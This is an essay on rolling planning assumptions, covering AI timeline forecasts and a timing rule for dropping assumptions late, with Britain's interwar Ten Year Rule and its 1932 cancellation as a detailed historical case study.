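# Rolling planning horizons for transformative AI and the cost of abandoning them late

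## What a rolling planning assumption is and how it can fail

A planning assumption is a statement about the future that an organisation agrees to act on, whether or not its members think it is the most likely outcome. Armies, treasuries and companies all use them because nobody can budget for every possible future. A common form assumes that some large event will not happen for a set number of years, so the organisation can put off paying to prepare for it. This saves money as long as the assumption holds, but someone has to notice when it stops holding, while there is still time to do the postponed work.

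The main historical case is Britain's Ten Year Rule. From August 1919, the armed services drew up their budgets on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. In 1928 the Cabinet made the assumption renew automatically until someone countermanded it. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932.

Plans that involve artificial intelligence (AI) can rest on assumptions of the same form, such as "no transformative AI within ten years", where transformative AI means AI with effects on society comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Often nobody has written these assumptions down.

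### Assumptions and forecasts

A forecast is a belief about what will happen, which anyone can score afterwards, while a planning assumption is a decision about what to prepare for. A cabinet can plan on "no great war for ten years" even if every minister puts the chance of such a war at 10%, because they would rather accept that risk than pay for the forces that would reduce it. Whether that is a good decision depends as much on the price of those forces and the damage a war would do without them as on the 10%.

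*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, defines an assumption as an assertion about the future, true or not, that underlies an organisation's current operations or plans. An assumption is important if its negation would force significant changes in the plan, regardless of how likely the negation is. The Army doctrine examined in the study assumed that American soldiers would fight alongside other nations' forces and that American long-range weapons would be effective. The assumption about allies was unimportant in this sense because fighting alone would not have changed the Army's operations, but ineffective weapons would have seriously undermined the doctrine.

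Planners can also act on an outcome they think unlikely. In March 2020, British officials wrote a "reasonable worst case" for the government to use in planning for Covid-19. According to the note published with the Cabinet Office's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 29 March 2020* (2020), the scenario should not be taken as a forecast of the most likely course of events. The note also describes two separate roles, with the government's scientific advisers assessing the evidence and a Cabinet Office secretariat advising which scenario to plan on.

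Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he was writing for, made the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year, partly because of that estimate. So a forecast alone cannot settle an argument about a planning assumption. Showing that an event has a 10% chance of happening does not establish whether an organisation should prepare for it.

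### Fixed, rolling and unstated terms

A fixed-term assumption applies until a set date, for example "no transformative AI before 2035", so the period it covers shrinks each year. At the end of 2026 it covers eight years, and at the end of 2032 it covers two. Eventually, whoever relies on it has to ask what comes after that date.

A rolling planning assumption names a length of time rather than a date, such as "no transformative AI within ten years", and is restated every year. It has a rolling horizon, which is a planning period of fixed length that restarts each day or year, so its end never gets closer. The wording stays the same, but the period it covers changes. In 2026 the assumption covers the period to 2036. In 2030 it covers the period to 2040, and the extra four years are a new claim that someone should have to defend.

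A rolling horizon also keeps pushing back the date when preparations need to start. Suppose a ministry needs seven years to prepare. If it assumes there will be no transformative AI before 2035 and wants to be ready by then, it has to begin in 2028. But if it assumes there will be none within ten years, it can always wait another three years. In 2026 it would plan to start in 2029, and in 2030 it would plan to start in 2033. As long as the ministry keeps restating the assumption, it will never reach its start date.

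Some budgets and timetables make sense only if transformative AI does not arrive, but don't state that assumption. The Congressional Budget Office, whose projections underlie budget debates in the US Congress, expects growth to moderate in the later years of its outlook to 2036. It lists faster productivity growth from generative AI as one of several factors that offset each other. *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, puts the productivity boost from AI at 0.1 percentage point and total growth at 1.8% a year, which would expand the economy by about a fifth in a decade.

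Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, another RAND study, that forecasters often express transformative AI as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ten times the projected 1.8% is 18% a year, which would make an economy roughly five times larger in a decade. The CBO has to publish some central path, and it can do so without deciding that such growth is impossible before 2036. But a department that builds its spending around that path is assuming such growth won't happen by then, even if nobody there has discussed it.

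Stated assumptions can turn into unstated ones. *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book by Dewar with the same title as the 1993 study, describes how organisations carry out a successful plan and then forget the assumptions that made it work. The assumptions become part of standard procedures and office culture, and people stop challenging them because everyone accepts them. This makes them hard to see from inside. In late 2000, for example, one manufacturer's plans all assumed a booming economy. When Dewar's team pointed this out, the head of planning seemed taken aback, then agreed to think through a couple of downturns. The market turned before the company had fully done so.

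### Why the milestone matters

Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgement, he added a more detailed version with three routes, any one of which would do:

- AI that could perform all the functions of human scientists in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
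- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of world wages.
- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition.

Even so, Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had made the comparison to the Industrial Revolution sound modest. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the harder problem that, even if one can list advances that might qualify, it is far from obvious what it would mean for them to cause change on that scale.

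A plan therefore needs a milestone that people can recognise, and the choice of milestone can move the forecast date by decades. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers when it would be feasible, ignoring adoption, for unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" by 2116.

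Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap in two ways. In one place they attribute it to deployment, saying that full automation requires economic adoption as well as capability, and in another to the framing of the question. The survey's wording favours the second explanation. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defines full automation as the point at which, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply, so this question is also about feasibility, not adoption. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together, and much of the gap looks like an effect of how the researchers worded the question.

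Other gaps reflect real differences between milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. One question defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, expected it in 2050. Another question used the task time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR that is unrelated to a planning horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The same experts gave even odds that a model would complete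 eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030.

Answers like these are AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated milestone. A timeline is best given as a probability distribution, because the median alone leaves out most of what a planner needs. The experts' distribution had a quarter of its probability before the end of 2039. Multiplying that by the 80% gives roughly a one-in-five chance that an office planning on "no AGI before 2040" will be wrong, even though the median is a decade later.

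A milestone can also mark different stages. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, its wide deployment, and its measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread much faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), but a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could still both be right. Measures against dangerous uses have to be ready when the capability first exists, while support for displaced workers is needed later, though building it can take years of legislation.

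### The timing rule

Whether an organisation drops an assumption in time depends on three intervals. *Lead time* runs from starting a preparation to having it ready. *Warning time* runs from the first evidence that would justify dropping the assumption to the event it ruled out. *Response delay* runs from dropping the assumption to spending money or changing policy as a result.

Write $C$ for the date of cancellation, $D$ for the response delay, $L$ for the lead time and $E$ for the date of the event. The preparations are late if

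$$C + D + L > E.$$

In an invented example, a ministry assumes no transformative AI within ten years and restates this every January. It has put off building a national centre for testing AI systems, which would take five years. Good evidence against the assumption appears in January 2030, but officials argue about it for two years and the ministry drops the assumption only in January 2032. The money arrives with the next budget, in January 2033. Transformative AI arrives in January 2036, two years before the centre opens in January 2038.

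The warning time was six years and the building work took only five, yet the centre is two years late. Counting back five years and then one more from 2036 gives 2030, so the last safe date for cancelling was the month the evidence appeared, which left the ministry no time for debate. It could have shortened the lead time while the assumption still stood, for instance by buying the site and training some of the staff. If that had cut five years to three, cancelling in 2032 would have been just soon enough. Dewar and colleagues call this kind of step a hedging action, meaning something an organisation does now to be better prepared if an assumption fails.

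Their own method follows the same arithmetic. For each action, planners ask whether they will get warning that the assumption is failing, and whether it will come early enough to complete the action. If so, they can wait. They can also wait if no warning is likely but the action is quick enough to help after the assumption has visibly failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now. In their example, an assumption may fail in 2000 and the response takes five years, so the money has to appear in the 1995 column of the budget. They were writing in 1993, when Army planners could not change the budget for the next two years, so a response that needed new money would have been delayed by two years even if planners had decided on it immediately.

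Warning time is usually the hardest interval to estimate, and with AI it may shrink because of AI R&D acceleration, which is how much faster AI progress runs because AI systems do part of the research. Sarma and colleagues describe a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which going from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace human researchers may take a few years, because each gain speeds up the next. If a ministry waits for the first clear speed-up before beginning a five-year preparation, and AI can replace human researchers three years after that speed-up, the preparation will be late even if the ministry starts immediately.

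### True and still harmful

An assumption can be correct every time anyone checks it and still leave an organisation unprepared. Suppose a government's rolling assumption is that transformative AI will not arrive within five years, its preparations take seven years, and transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033. The assumption stays true until the end of 2028. Even if the government recognises immediately that the assumption has become false and starts preparing that day, it will not be ready until the end of 2035, two years late.

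The fault is that the horizon is too short. Expecting nothing within five years justifies postponing a preparation that takes two years, but not one that takes seven. A rolling horizon has to be at least as long as the lead time plus the response delay plus the time people will take to accept the evidence. Dewar and colleagues accordingly set the far end of the planning period by the longest lead time among the necessary actions. If an assumption looks safe for 25 years and needs eight years of preparation, work can wait another 17 years, but if it looks safe for 20 years and needs 20 years of preparation, work has to start today. On this view, a round number such as ten years is a sensible horizon only if somebody has compared it with the lead times.

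### Holding too long and dropping too soon

An organisation can hold an assumption too long and prepare late, or drop it too soon and pay for preparations it did not yet need. With AI, Sarma and colleagues argue, holding too long could mean that dangerous capabilities are in use without safeguards and that governments improvise rules in a crisis. Dropping too soon could mean compliance costs that favour large companies over new ones, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody pursues. They add that the harms of acting early are diffuse and easy to underweight, since nobody can count the innovations that never happened. They also warn that an appeal to catastrophe, pushed far enough, can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending. That seems right, so a general preference for caution is not enough to decide when to drop an assumption.

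One way to guard against both errors is to agree in advance on which observations would count as evidence. Such an observation can be a review trigger, which obliges someone to re-examine an assumption, or a cancellation trigger, which ends the assumption unless someone with authority renews it. If everyone is too busy to act, the assumption survives a review trigger but lapses after a cancellation trigger.

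Sarma and colleagues suggest observations that would call for revising longer timelines, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. These are closer to review triggers. They are wary of automatic responses because AI has already passed several thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically.

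If no clear signal comes, Dewar and colleagues have the organisation start work anyway once the time left before the assumption could plausibly fail has shrunk to the lead time. This backstop works for a fixed term but cannot work for a rolling one that is longer than the lead time, because each restatement postpones the earliest date of failure by another year.

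## The Ten Year Rule from 1919 to 1928

In August 1919, nine months after the end of the First World War, Britain's War Cabinet told the armed services to revise their estimates, the annual requests to Parliament for money. They were to assume that the British Empire would fight no great war in the next ten years and so needed no Expeditionary Force, the army Britain had sent to France in 1914 (quoted in Peden 2009, *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939*).

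The assumption was meant to save money, and Peden explains that it helped the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, get the cuts he needed to balance his budget. Ministers also had some reason to believe it. Germany had lost the war, and the Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, told the House of Commons that month that his generation was unlikely to have any great eagerness for another. But ten years looks like a round number, since nothing in the wording connects it to the time it takes to build a battleship or train an army.

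Many accounts credit the Ten Year Rule to Winston Churchill, who was then Secretary of State for War and Air. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, denies that Churchill instigated it, and Silverman (1971), in *The Ten Year Rule*, treats it as an initiative of the War Cabinet. The rule's origin has attracted attention because Churchill spent the 1930s denouncing the gaps in Britain's defences, and his critics have answered that he created them. His part in the 1928 change to the rule, when he was Chancellor, is much clearer.

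### The fixed rule in use, 1919 to 1924

The best evidence of how the services treated the instruction in its first two years is a secret report of December 1921. The Chancellor had asked the Committee on National Expenditure (1921), under Sir Eric Geddes, to find savings across the government, and it reviewed the services' provisional estimates for 1922–23 with the instruction in mind. The report's wording of the instruction differs slightly from the one Peden quotes, omitting the Expeditionary Force and adding that the services should provide for "the possible expansion of trained units" in an emergency. That addition is a hedging action in Dewar and colleagues' sense, because it keeps some ability to grow in case the assumption fails.

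The committee found little sign that the services were planning for ten years of peace. The Army wanted to keep six infantry divisions and a cavalry division at home, as it had before 1914, but with tanks and heavier artillery. Those divisions had formed most of the Expeditionary Force in 1914. The Navy worked to a "One-Power Standard", which required enough strength to protect the Empire and its sea routes against any one other naval power. The standard depended on the size of foreign fleets, not the chance of war, so an admiral could accept that war was unlikely and still ask for more ships.

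Together the three services were asking for £175.7 million, up from £80.4 million in 1914–15, and for nearly 362,000 people, up from 333,000. Much of the extra money reflected higher post-war pay and prices. Navy wages per man, for instance, were about two and a half times what they had been in 1913–14. Still, the committee thought it remarkable that Britain should be paying for more fighting power than ever before when Europe was exhausted and Germany was no longer a menace.

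So the committee used the assumption to argue for cuts. It wrote that the Admiralty's plans took "too little account of the period of peace" that the government had said to expect. It suggested moving some fully crewed battleships into reserve and selling some of those already there. It also proposed cutting the number of sailors allotted to auxiliary ships, shore establishments and the coastguard from about 36,700 to 15,800. One of its reasons was that war had been imminent in 1914 and was now a remote possibility.

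The committee's main remedy for achieving these savings, however, was for the government to tell each service how much money it could have and let it plan within that sum. Such a spending limit works whether or not anyone believes in ten years of peace, so it is hard to attribute the cuts that followed to the rule.

In these years the assumption still had an end date. The committee argued that keeping old battleships in commission would not make them a match for newer ones "eight years hence", and eight years from December 1921 is the end of 1929, about when the ten years ended. The clearest evidence is an exchange from March 1923 in Hansard (1923), the official record of Parliament. Commander Bellairs, an MP, asked whether the services were still to assume there would be no great war "for 10 years from 1919", and the Prime Minister said they were. By then a little over six of the ten years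 remained.

Governments were already keeping the rule by default. In February 1924 Bellairs asked Ramsay MacDonald, who had just formed the first Labour government, whether his government endorsed the instruction as the previous two had. According to Hansard (1924), MacDonald recited the wording from the Geddes committee's report and replied that his government had "not had occasion specifically to revise that instruction". He dated the instruction to 1919, so about five and a half of its ten years were left.

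Ministers also made assumptions about how much warning they would get. In 1925 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on defence, discussed the future of the naval base at Singapore. The Foreign Secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the committee that danger signs in Europe would precede any major clash in the Far East. If he was right, Britain could delay some of its preparations against Japan while Europe stayed quiet.

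### The 1928 change

By the summer of 1928, about one year of the original ten remained. If the ten years were still counted from August 1919, the assumption would expire partway through the period covered by the 1929–30 estimates, April 1929 to March 1930. Ministers had to let it lapse, set a new date or change its form.

Churchill, Chancellor since 1924, raised the matter in June, during an argument between the Treasury and the Admiralty over naval spending. The minute headed *The Basis of Navy Estimates* (1928) describes his proposal that the Committee of Imperial Defence should advise on the "general assumptions which should now govern our preparations for war". A smaller committee on the naval programme would then take up the correspondence between the two departments. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the Navy, wanted the full Committee of Imperial Defence to discuss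 the detail first, but Churchill preferred to settle the general assumptions before arguing about particular ships and guns. The Cabinet agreed to ask for the general assumptions, along with advice on anti-aircraft guns for the fleet.

The Committee of Imperial Defence met on 5 July and made three recommendations, which the Cabinet had before it later that month. They appear in the minute headed *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928):

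- For the purpose of framing the services' estimates, everyone should assume "that at any given date there will be no major war for ten years".
- The committee should review this every year before the services drew up their estimates, and no later than June. Its Secretary had to remind the Prime Minister at the right moment and take his instructions about putting the subject on the agenda.
- Any British government department had a duty to ask for a review at any other time if it thought that changed circumstances made the assumption doubtful. The governments of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire, had a right to do the same.

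The Cabinet (1928) papers show that the item was on the agenda for 18 July. According to Bell, the outcome was a rule that applied at any given date until someone formally cancelled it.

The words "at any given date" turned a fixed term into a rolling one. In July 1928 the assumption ran to July 1938, and a year later it would run to July 1939 without anyone having argued for the extra year. The text also contains nothing like the earlier provision for expanding trained units in an emergency.

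The safeguards were a yearly review date, a named official with a duty to raise the subject, and a way for others to raise it sooner, which is more than many organisations have. But the Secretary's duty was only to remind the Prime Minister, who could leave the subject off the agenda. If the committee did not meet, or could not agree, the assumption carried on. The recommendations also named no observation, such as a rival's shipbuilding programme or a broken treaty, that would count as a change of circumstances. A department that wanted a review had to argue that things had changed enough, and its colleagues could always answer that they had not.

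The 1928 change shifted the burden of proof. Under the 1919 wording, the assumption was due to expire in August 1929, and anyone who wanted to keep saving money after that would have needed the Cabinet to adopt a new one. Under the 1928 wording, the savings continued by default, and the people who wanted more arms had to make the case. These were mostly the armed services, whose warnings were easy to discount because the Treasury expected them to ask for more money in any year. Diplomats and other officials with no budget to gain might have been more persuasive, but they had less reason to start the argument.

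The timetable also caused a delay. If the committee had decided in June to drop the assumption, new money would have come with the next ordinary estimates the following April, about ten months later. The battleships or guns would have taken longer still.

### Balfour's objection

Arthur Balfour, a former Prime Minister, told the Committee of Imperial Defence that nobody could say "from any one moment" that war was impossible for the next ten years. He said it would be most dangerous to suggest that Britain could be "nine and a half years away from preparedness".

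Balfour almost certainly made this remark in the discussion of July 1928, though some short accounts of the rule put it next to the 1919 decision and leave its date unclear. The War Cabinet made the 1919 decision, while Balfour was speaking in the Committee of Imperial Defence, which proposed the rolling version. His phrase "from any one moment" also looks like a direct answer to "at any given date", which has no equivalent in the 1919 wording. Balfour was back in the Cabinet in 1928, as Lord President of the Council.

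The objection is strongest against the rolling version. Suppose some part of Britain's defences would take nine and a half years to put right. The fixed rule assumed peace until August 1929, so work had to begin by February 1920 to finish in time. Under the rolling rule, the services could postpone it indefinitely, like any preparation that takes less time than the horizon.

Under the fixed rule, Britain could be nine and a half years from readiness for war in early 1920. The permitted gap shrank to five years by August 1924 and to one year by August 1928. The rolling rule reset it to ten years.

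Even so, there are arguments for the rolling version. The 1929 date was arbitrary, and by 1928 hardly anybody had grounds to expect a great war the following year. Bringing all three services to full readiness by then would have been expensive and produced weapons that were ageing by the time war came. The assumption was also correct at the time. Britain went to war in September 1939, so every ten-year period beginning between August 1919 and August 1929 passed without a great war. A Treasury official could fairly have told Balfour that the rule was a budget instruction that ministers could withdraw as soon as the outlook changed.

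That answer works only if the outlook changes early enough. Balfour needed only to point out that if Britain let itself fall nine and a half years behind, it would need more than nine and a half years of warning to recover, and nobody could promise that. He could argue this without claiming that war was likely, or even that the assumption was wrong. The Treasury could have answered him by showing that no important preparation took nearly that long, or by exempting the slow ones from the rule. Neither the June nor the July minute mentions lead times.

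### How much the rule changed

For decades, historians treated the rule as the basis of the Treasury's control over the services from 1919 to 1932. John Ferris challenged this in the 1980s, first in *Treasury Control, the Ten Year Rule and British Service Policies, 1919-1924* (1987). According to Bell's summary, Ferris showed that the Treasury had far from unlimited power over service estimates in the early years, that the rule had little effect on service policies before 1924, and that it began to work in the familiar way only between 1924 and 1926. The Geddes committee's complaints fit this well, since the Army was still asking for its pre-war divisions two years after the instruction.

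The later 1920s are awkward for the older view. Churchill was Chancellor from 1924 to 1929, when the rule was a regular Treasury weapon, but Ferris (1989), in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, found that he reduced the estimates far less between 1925 and 1929 than his predecessors had in 1921–22 or 1922–24, or than his successors would between 1929 and 1932. He cut only some of the programmes the services proposed and left their existing strength alone. Bell accepts that Churchill used the rule to strengthen the Treasury's position, but thinks its effect even in the 1920s was more modest than historians have generally recognised.

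So the biggest cuts came when the rule mattered least, and they were smaller once it mattered more. This is good evidence that the rule did not drive the overall fall in spending, but weaker evidence that it did no harm. A government that refuses new programmes may spend about as much as the year before, and its forces may look just as strong, while it fails to start building the ships and guns it will need in ten years. Ferris later argued that Britain had the largest and most modern fleet in the world in the 1920s but lost its supremacy in the 1930s, and that by 1935 the fleet was among the oldest. One would expect roughly this pattern from postponed building, although depression-era cuts and naval treaties could also have produced it.

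Such an effect is most likely to be found in the services' plans against Japan. The Oxford thesis *The making of imperial defence policy in Britain, 1926-1934* describes two constants of the period: the need to reorganise imperial defence to meet a perceived Japanese threat, and the Treasury's opposition to the very idea. Once the 1928 wording was in force, the Treasury could point out that the Cabinet had told everyone to assume no major war, and it no longer had to show that Japan was harmless.

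### The spending figures

The spending totals usually quoted make the rule look far more powerful than this. One series, traced to Paul Kennedy's *The Realities behind Diplomacy* (1981), shows defence spending falling from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million in 1921–22. International School History's teaching page *The Ten Year Rule* gives £692 million and £115 million for the same years, and describes the rule as justifying immediate cuts. Both series are usually quoted without a definition of defence spending, and they differ by too much for rounding to explain.

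The starting figures could differ for a legitimate reason, such as how each series counts the cost of winding up the war. But the £115 million for 1921–22 cannot be the total for all three services. The Committee on National Expenditure gave the Navy's net estimate for that year as £82.5 million and the estimate for British forces in the Middle East as £27 million, which would leave £5.5 million for the Air Force and the rest of the Army. The Army requested £64 million for its forces outside the Middle East the following year. The £115 million may belong to a later year. Kennedy's £189 million is consistent with the £175.7 million that the services requested for 1922–23.

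Whichever series is right, a comparison that starts in 1919–20 is misleading because it counts a large part of the demobilisation as an effect of the rule. The Army alone had spent £824 million in the year to March 1919, and it had nearly 1.8 million men on the Western Front at the Armistice. Most of them would have gone home whatever the Cabinet assumed about the next war.

Even the cuts of 1922 had several causes. In May 1921 the Treasury had told all departments, civil and military, that ordinary spending must fall from £603 million to £490 million, and the Chancellor later asked for more cuts. The Geddes committee looked for savings in defence, but also in education, health and pensions, where the ten-year assumption about war did not apply. It noted that many of the reductions departments had already offered followed automatically from falling prices and wages. Its calculations excluded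 anything that might come from the Washington Conference, where the naval powers were then negotiating limits on their fleets.

### What the Cabinet records leave out

Much of what historians know about the rule comes from the papers of the Cabinet and its committees. In *Grand Strategy*, the official history of British rearmament, Gibbs warns that Cabinet records seldom describe what happened inside departments before a proposal reached ministers or after ministers had agreed a total. He adds that it would be dangerous to assume departments could then spend their money without further Treasury interference.

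The Cabinet minutes have a serious gap as evidence of the rule's influence, because they would not record any requests that the rule deterred officials from making. An Admiralty official who knew that the Cabinet assumed ten years of peace might never have drafted a request for a new dockyard, so the minutes would contain no refusal. Measuring the rule by the cuts that ministers made to estimates would also miss this effect. Ferris and Bell may therefore understate the rule's influence in the later 1920s, but the minutes could not show by how much.

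The records are much better on procedure. They establish the wording, dates and order of events in 1928, and they show that experienced ministers adopted a rolling assumption despite a clear warning about it. Historians study the Ten Year Rule because a great war followed it, and they would have had much less reason to study the same assumption if thirty years of peace had followed. The records therefore can't show how often such assumptions end badly.

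## The 1932 cancellation and what the delay cost

The Cabinet dropped the Ten Year Rule on 23 March 1932, but the people working under it had been complaining for years. In February 1928, five months before the rule took its rolling form, the Chiefs of Staff, the professional heads of the three services, discussed what the government expected of them in the Far East. *The Threats We Face* (Hutton, 2025) quotes the Admiralty and the War Office saying that many of these tasks "could not be carried out for at least ten years". If they were right, Britain already needed more than ten years of warning there, and a ten-year horizon was too short when ministers adopted it.

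### Doubts in 1930 and 1931

The rule survived the yearly reviews due in 1929, 1930 and 1931. By 1931 Ramsay MacDonald, Prime Minister again since June 1929, had come to think the state of the world no longer justified it. His Foreign Secretary, Arthur Henderson, wanted to keep it and got his way. Henderson was about to preside over the Disarmament Conference at Geneva, and a British decision to start preparing for a great war would have been awkward just before it opened.

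Two of the Chiefs of Staff set out their complaints that year. The First Sea Lord, Sir Frederick Field, reported that the rule and the need for economy had weakened the Navy so far that it could not properly protect British trade in a war. Field Marshal Sir George Milne, the head of the Army, pointed out that it could mobilise only two infantry divisions and two cavalry brigades in the first three months of a war. In 1914 it had mobilised six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in three weeks. Milne added that the government's military advisers had accepted the risk of such reductions because the Cabinet thought a major war unlikely for ten years. (His figures come from a page of Gibbs's official history that the forum user NOMISYRRUC copied out.)

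An assumption like "no major war for ten years" can become dangerous because war has come closer or because preparing for it takes longer. Field and Milne reported that the forces were further from being ready, which could be true even if war was no nearer. The 1928 safeguards did not set a level of unreadiness that would require a review.

Meanwhile, ministers were adding to the backlog. The naval base at Singapore was supposed to receive the main fleet in a war with Japan. According to Hutton, the Labour government suspended all work there not already under contract, partly to save money and partly to create a good atmosphere before the London Naval Conference of 1930. In October 1930 the Cabinet paused the project for five years.

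### Manchuria, Shanghai and the Cabinet's decision

On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers staged an explosion on a railway near Mukden and used it as a pretext to seize Manchuria. Three days later Britain left the gold standard. The Cabinet did not discuss Manchuria at any length until 11 November.

The evidence was also harder to interpret at the time than it seems now. Hutton shows that many British officials sympathised with Japan, which they saw as more dependable than China and a useful barrier against the Soviet Union. In October the War Office's director of military operations and intelligence wrote that Japanese policy in the region had on the whole been moderate. Britain had little trade in Manchuria, and ministers worried mainly that China's appeal to the League of Nations would force them to take sides.

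Fighting broke out on the night of 28 January 1932 in Shanghai, the centre of British commerce and investment in the region. On 2 February the service ministers told a Cabinet committee that British forces in the Far East could not oppose Japan in any way. Later that month a Japanese division landed near the city under fire, and its skill surprised British officers.

The Chiefs of Staff completed their annual review on 23 February. They blamed the Ten Year Rule, complained of a "spirit of complacent optimism" in government and society, and warned that the armaments industry was "shrinking to a dangerous extent". A second report in early March described Hong Kong as almost defenceless and Singapore's local naval defences as non-existent. The Treasury replied that Britain could neither fight nor afford a major war in the Far East, and that for the moment the financial risks exceeded any others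 it could estimate.

The Committee of Imperial Defence met on 22 March and the Cabinet dropped the rule the next day. Ministers added that the decision did not justify "an expanding expenditure" without regard to the country's "very serious financial and economic situation" (quoted in Duncan Weldon, *The fourth arm of defence*, Engelsberg Ideas). They had accepted the Chiefs of Staff's account of the danger but followed the Treasury on how to respond. Hutton finds that, apart from ending the rule, they promised only to reconsider how to finish the base at Singapore.

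### Two years without much new money

In the same month as the cancellation, the House of Commons was debating how to spend less. On 7 March the Admiralty's spokesman said it would order one flotilla of destroyers a year, partly so that too many would not wear out at once and partly because it hoped for a settlement at Geneva (Hansard, 1932). The next day an MP moved an amendment that called arms spending "a crushing burden on the peoples of the world" (Hansard, 1932). In July, more than three months after the cancellation, the government told Parliament that cuts in the size of armies had consistently been at the forefront of its proposals for land disarmament (Hansard, 1932).

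The Disarmament Conference sat from 1932 to 1934. While it lasted, Britain observed an "armament truce" that again delayed a plan for 52 home-defence air squadrons. Germany walked out in October 1933. In November, twenty months after the cancellation, the British government set up the Defence Requirements Committee, made up of the Chiefs of Staff and senior officials.

The committee's job was to find what Gibbs calls deficiencies, the gaps between the forces Britain had and the forces it had planned in the 1920s but never completed. Those plans were already out of date. The 52-squadron scheme, for example, was meant to match the French air force of 1923, because France was then the strongest air power within reach. So the Cabinet had dropped the assumption but kept the plans that went with it. In July 1935 ministers finally told their advisers to stop filling old gaps and work out what national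 defence now required. The new programmes became policy in early 1936, which Gibbs treats as the real beginning of rearmament.

The first report still had some effect. According to an article in War on the Rocks, policymakers had chosen Germany as the country of primary concern by early 1934. The Cabinet debated the committee's proposals between May and July and scaled them back, although, according to the Council on Geostrategy's online magazine, it kept their overall intent. In the autumn the Cabinet decided to correct the accumulated deficiencies over five years. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of the official history of war production, points out that this implicitly halved the period in which Britain expected no war, from ten years to five.

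Organisations that needed little money were slow as well. The police Special Branch in Singapore was very good at catching communists, but Hutton finds that it had no section on Japanese espionage until 1934 and did not fully staff it until 1936. In 1935 it still had no British officer who knew spoken and written Japanese.

### Counting the delays

Britain declared war on 3 September 1939, so the assumption of no major war for ten years first became false on 3 September 1929. The Cabinet dropped it about two and a half years later, and spending rose clearly about two years after that.

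| Event | Date | Time left before the war |
|---|---|---|
| The assumption became false | September 1929 | 10 years |
| Japan began to occupy Manchuria | September 1931 | 8 years |
| The Cabinet dropped the rule | March 1932 | 7 years 5 months |
| The first financial year with a clear rise in spending began | April 1934 | 5 years 5 months |
| The Cabinet adopted programmes designed for the new threats | Early 1936 | About 3½ years |
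| Arms orders could claim some priority over civilian ones | March 1938 | About 1½ years |

At most, part of the first two and a half years can fairly be called a failure of recognition. In September 1929 nobody had good grounds to expect a great war within ten years. Germany was a republic on fairly good terms with its neighbours, and Hitler led a small party. A pessimist might count the delay from September 1930, when the Nazis became the second-largest party in the German parliament, which makes it eighteen months. Counted from the invasion of Manchuria, the delay is only six months, which is quick for a Cabinet in a financial crisis.

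The response took much longer than those six months. It took two years if it ended with the funding of April 1934, and about four if it ended with the programmes of 1936. So most of Britain's delay after the evidence appeared came after the rule was cancelled.

The cancellation came seven years and five months before the war. Under the timing rule, a response delay of two years meant that Britain could finish only preparations that took less than five years and five months, and a delay of four years reduced that limit to three years and five months. The five-year programme of autumn 1934 was due to end in autumn 1939, around the time the war began, so it had no margin for late deliveries or for a larger German air force than expected. A five-year programme started in the spring of 1932 would have ended in 1937.

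Luck also played a part. The Cabinet ended the rule because of Japan, which did not attack the British Empire until December 1941. Hitler became Chancellor of Germany ten months after the rule ended. Alarm about Japan had given Britain a head start against Germany, but Britain used up most of it before spending much on rearmament.

### Spending and shortages

Weldon's essay in Engelsberg Ideas puts total spending on the services at just over £100 million in 1932–33 and £113.9 million in 1934–35, which was 2.8% of national income. It reached £262 million in 1937–38 and £382.5 million, or 7.7% of national income, in 1938–39. Much of any defence budget goes on pay, food and upkeep, however. Spending on equipment, which *Early Replacement* estimates separately, shows more directly when rearmament happened (figures in £ millions):

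| Financial year | Army | Navy | Air Force | Royal Ordnance Factories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1933–34 | 6.9 | 20.9 | 9.4 | nil | 37.2 |
| 1934–35 | 8.5 | 24.2 | 9.9 | nil | 42.6 |
| 1935–36 | 12.5 | 29.6 | 18.6 | nil | 60.7 |
| 1936–37 | 21.4 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 1.5 | 104.2 |
| 1937–38 | 44.3 | 63.2 | 66.0 | 8.7 | 182.2 |
| 1938–39 | 67.6 | 82.9 | 109.9 | 12.7 | 273.1 |

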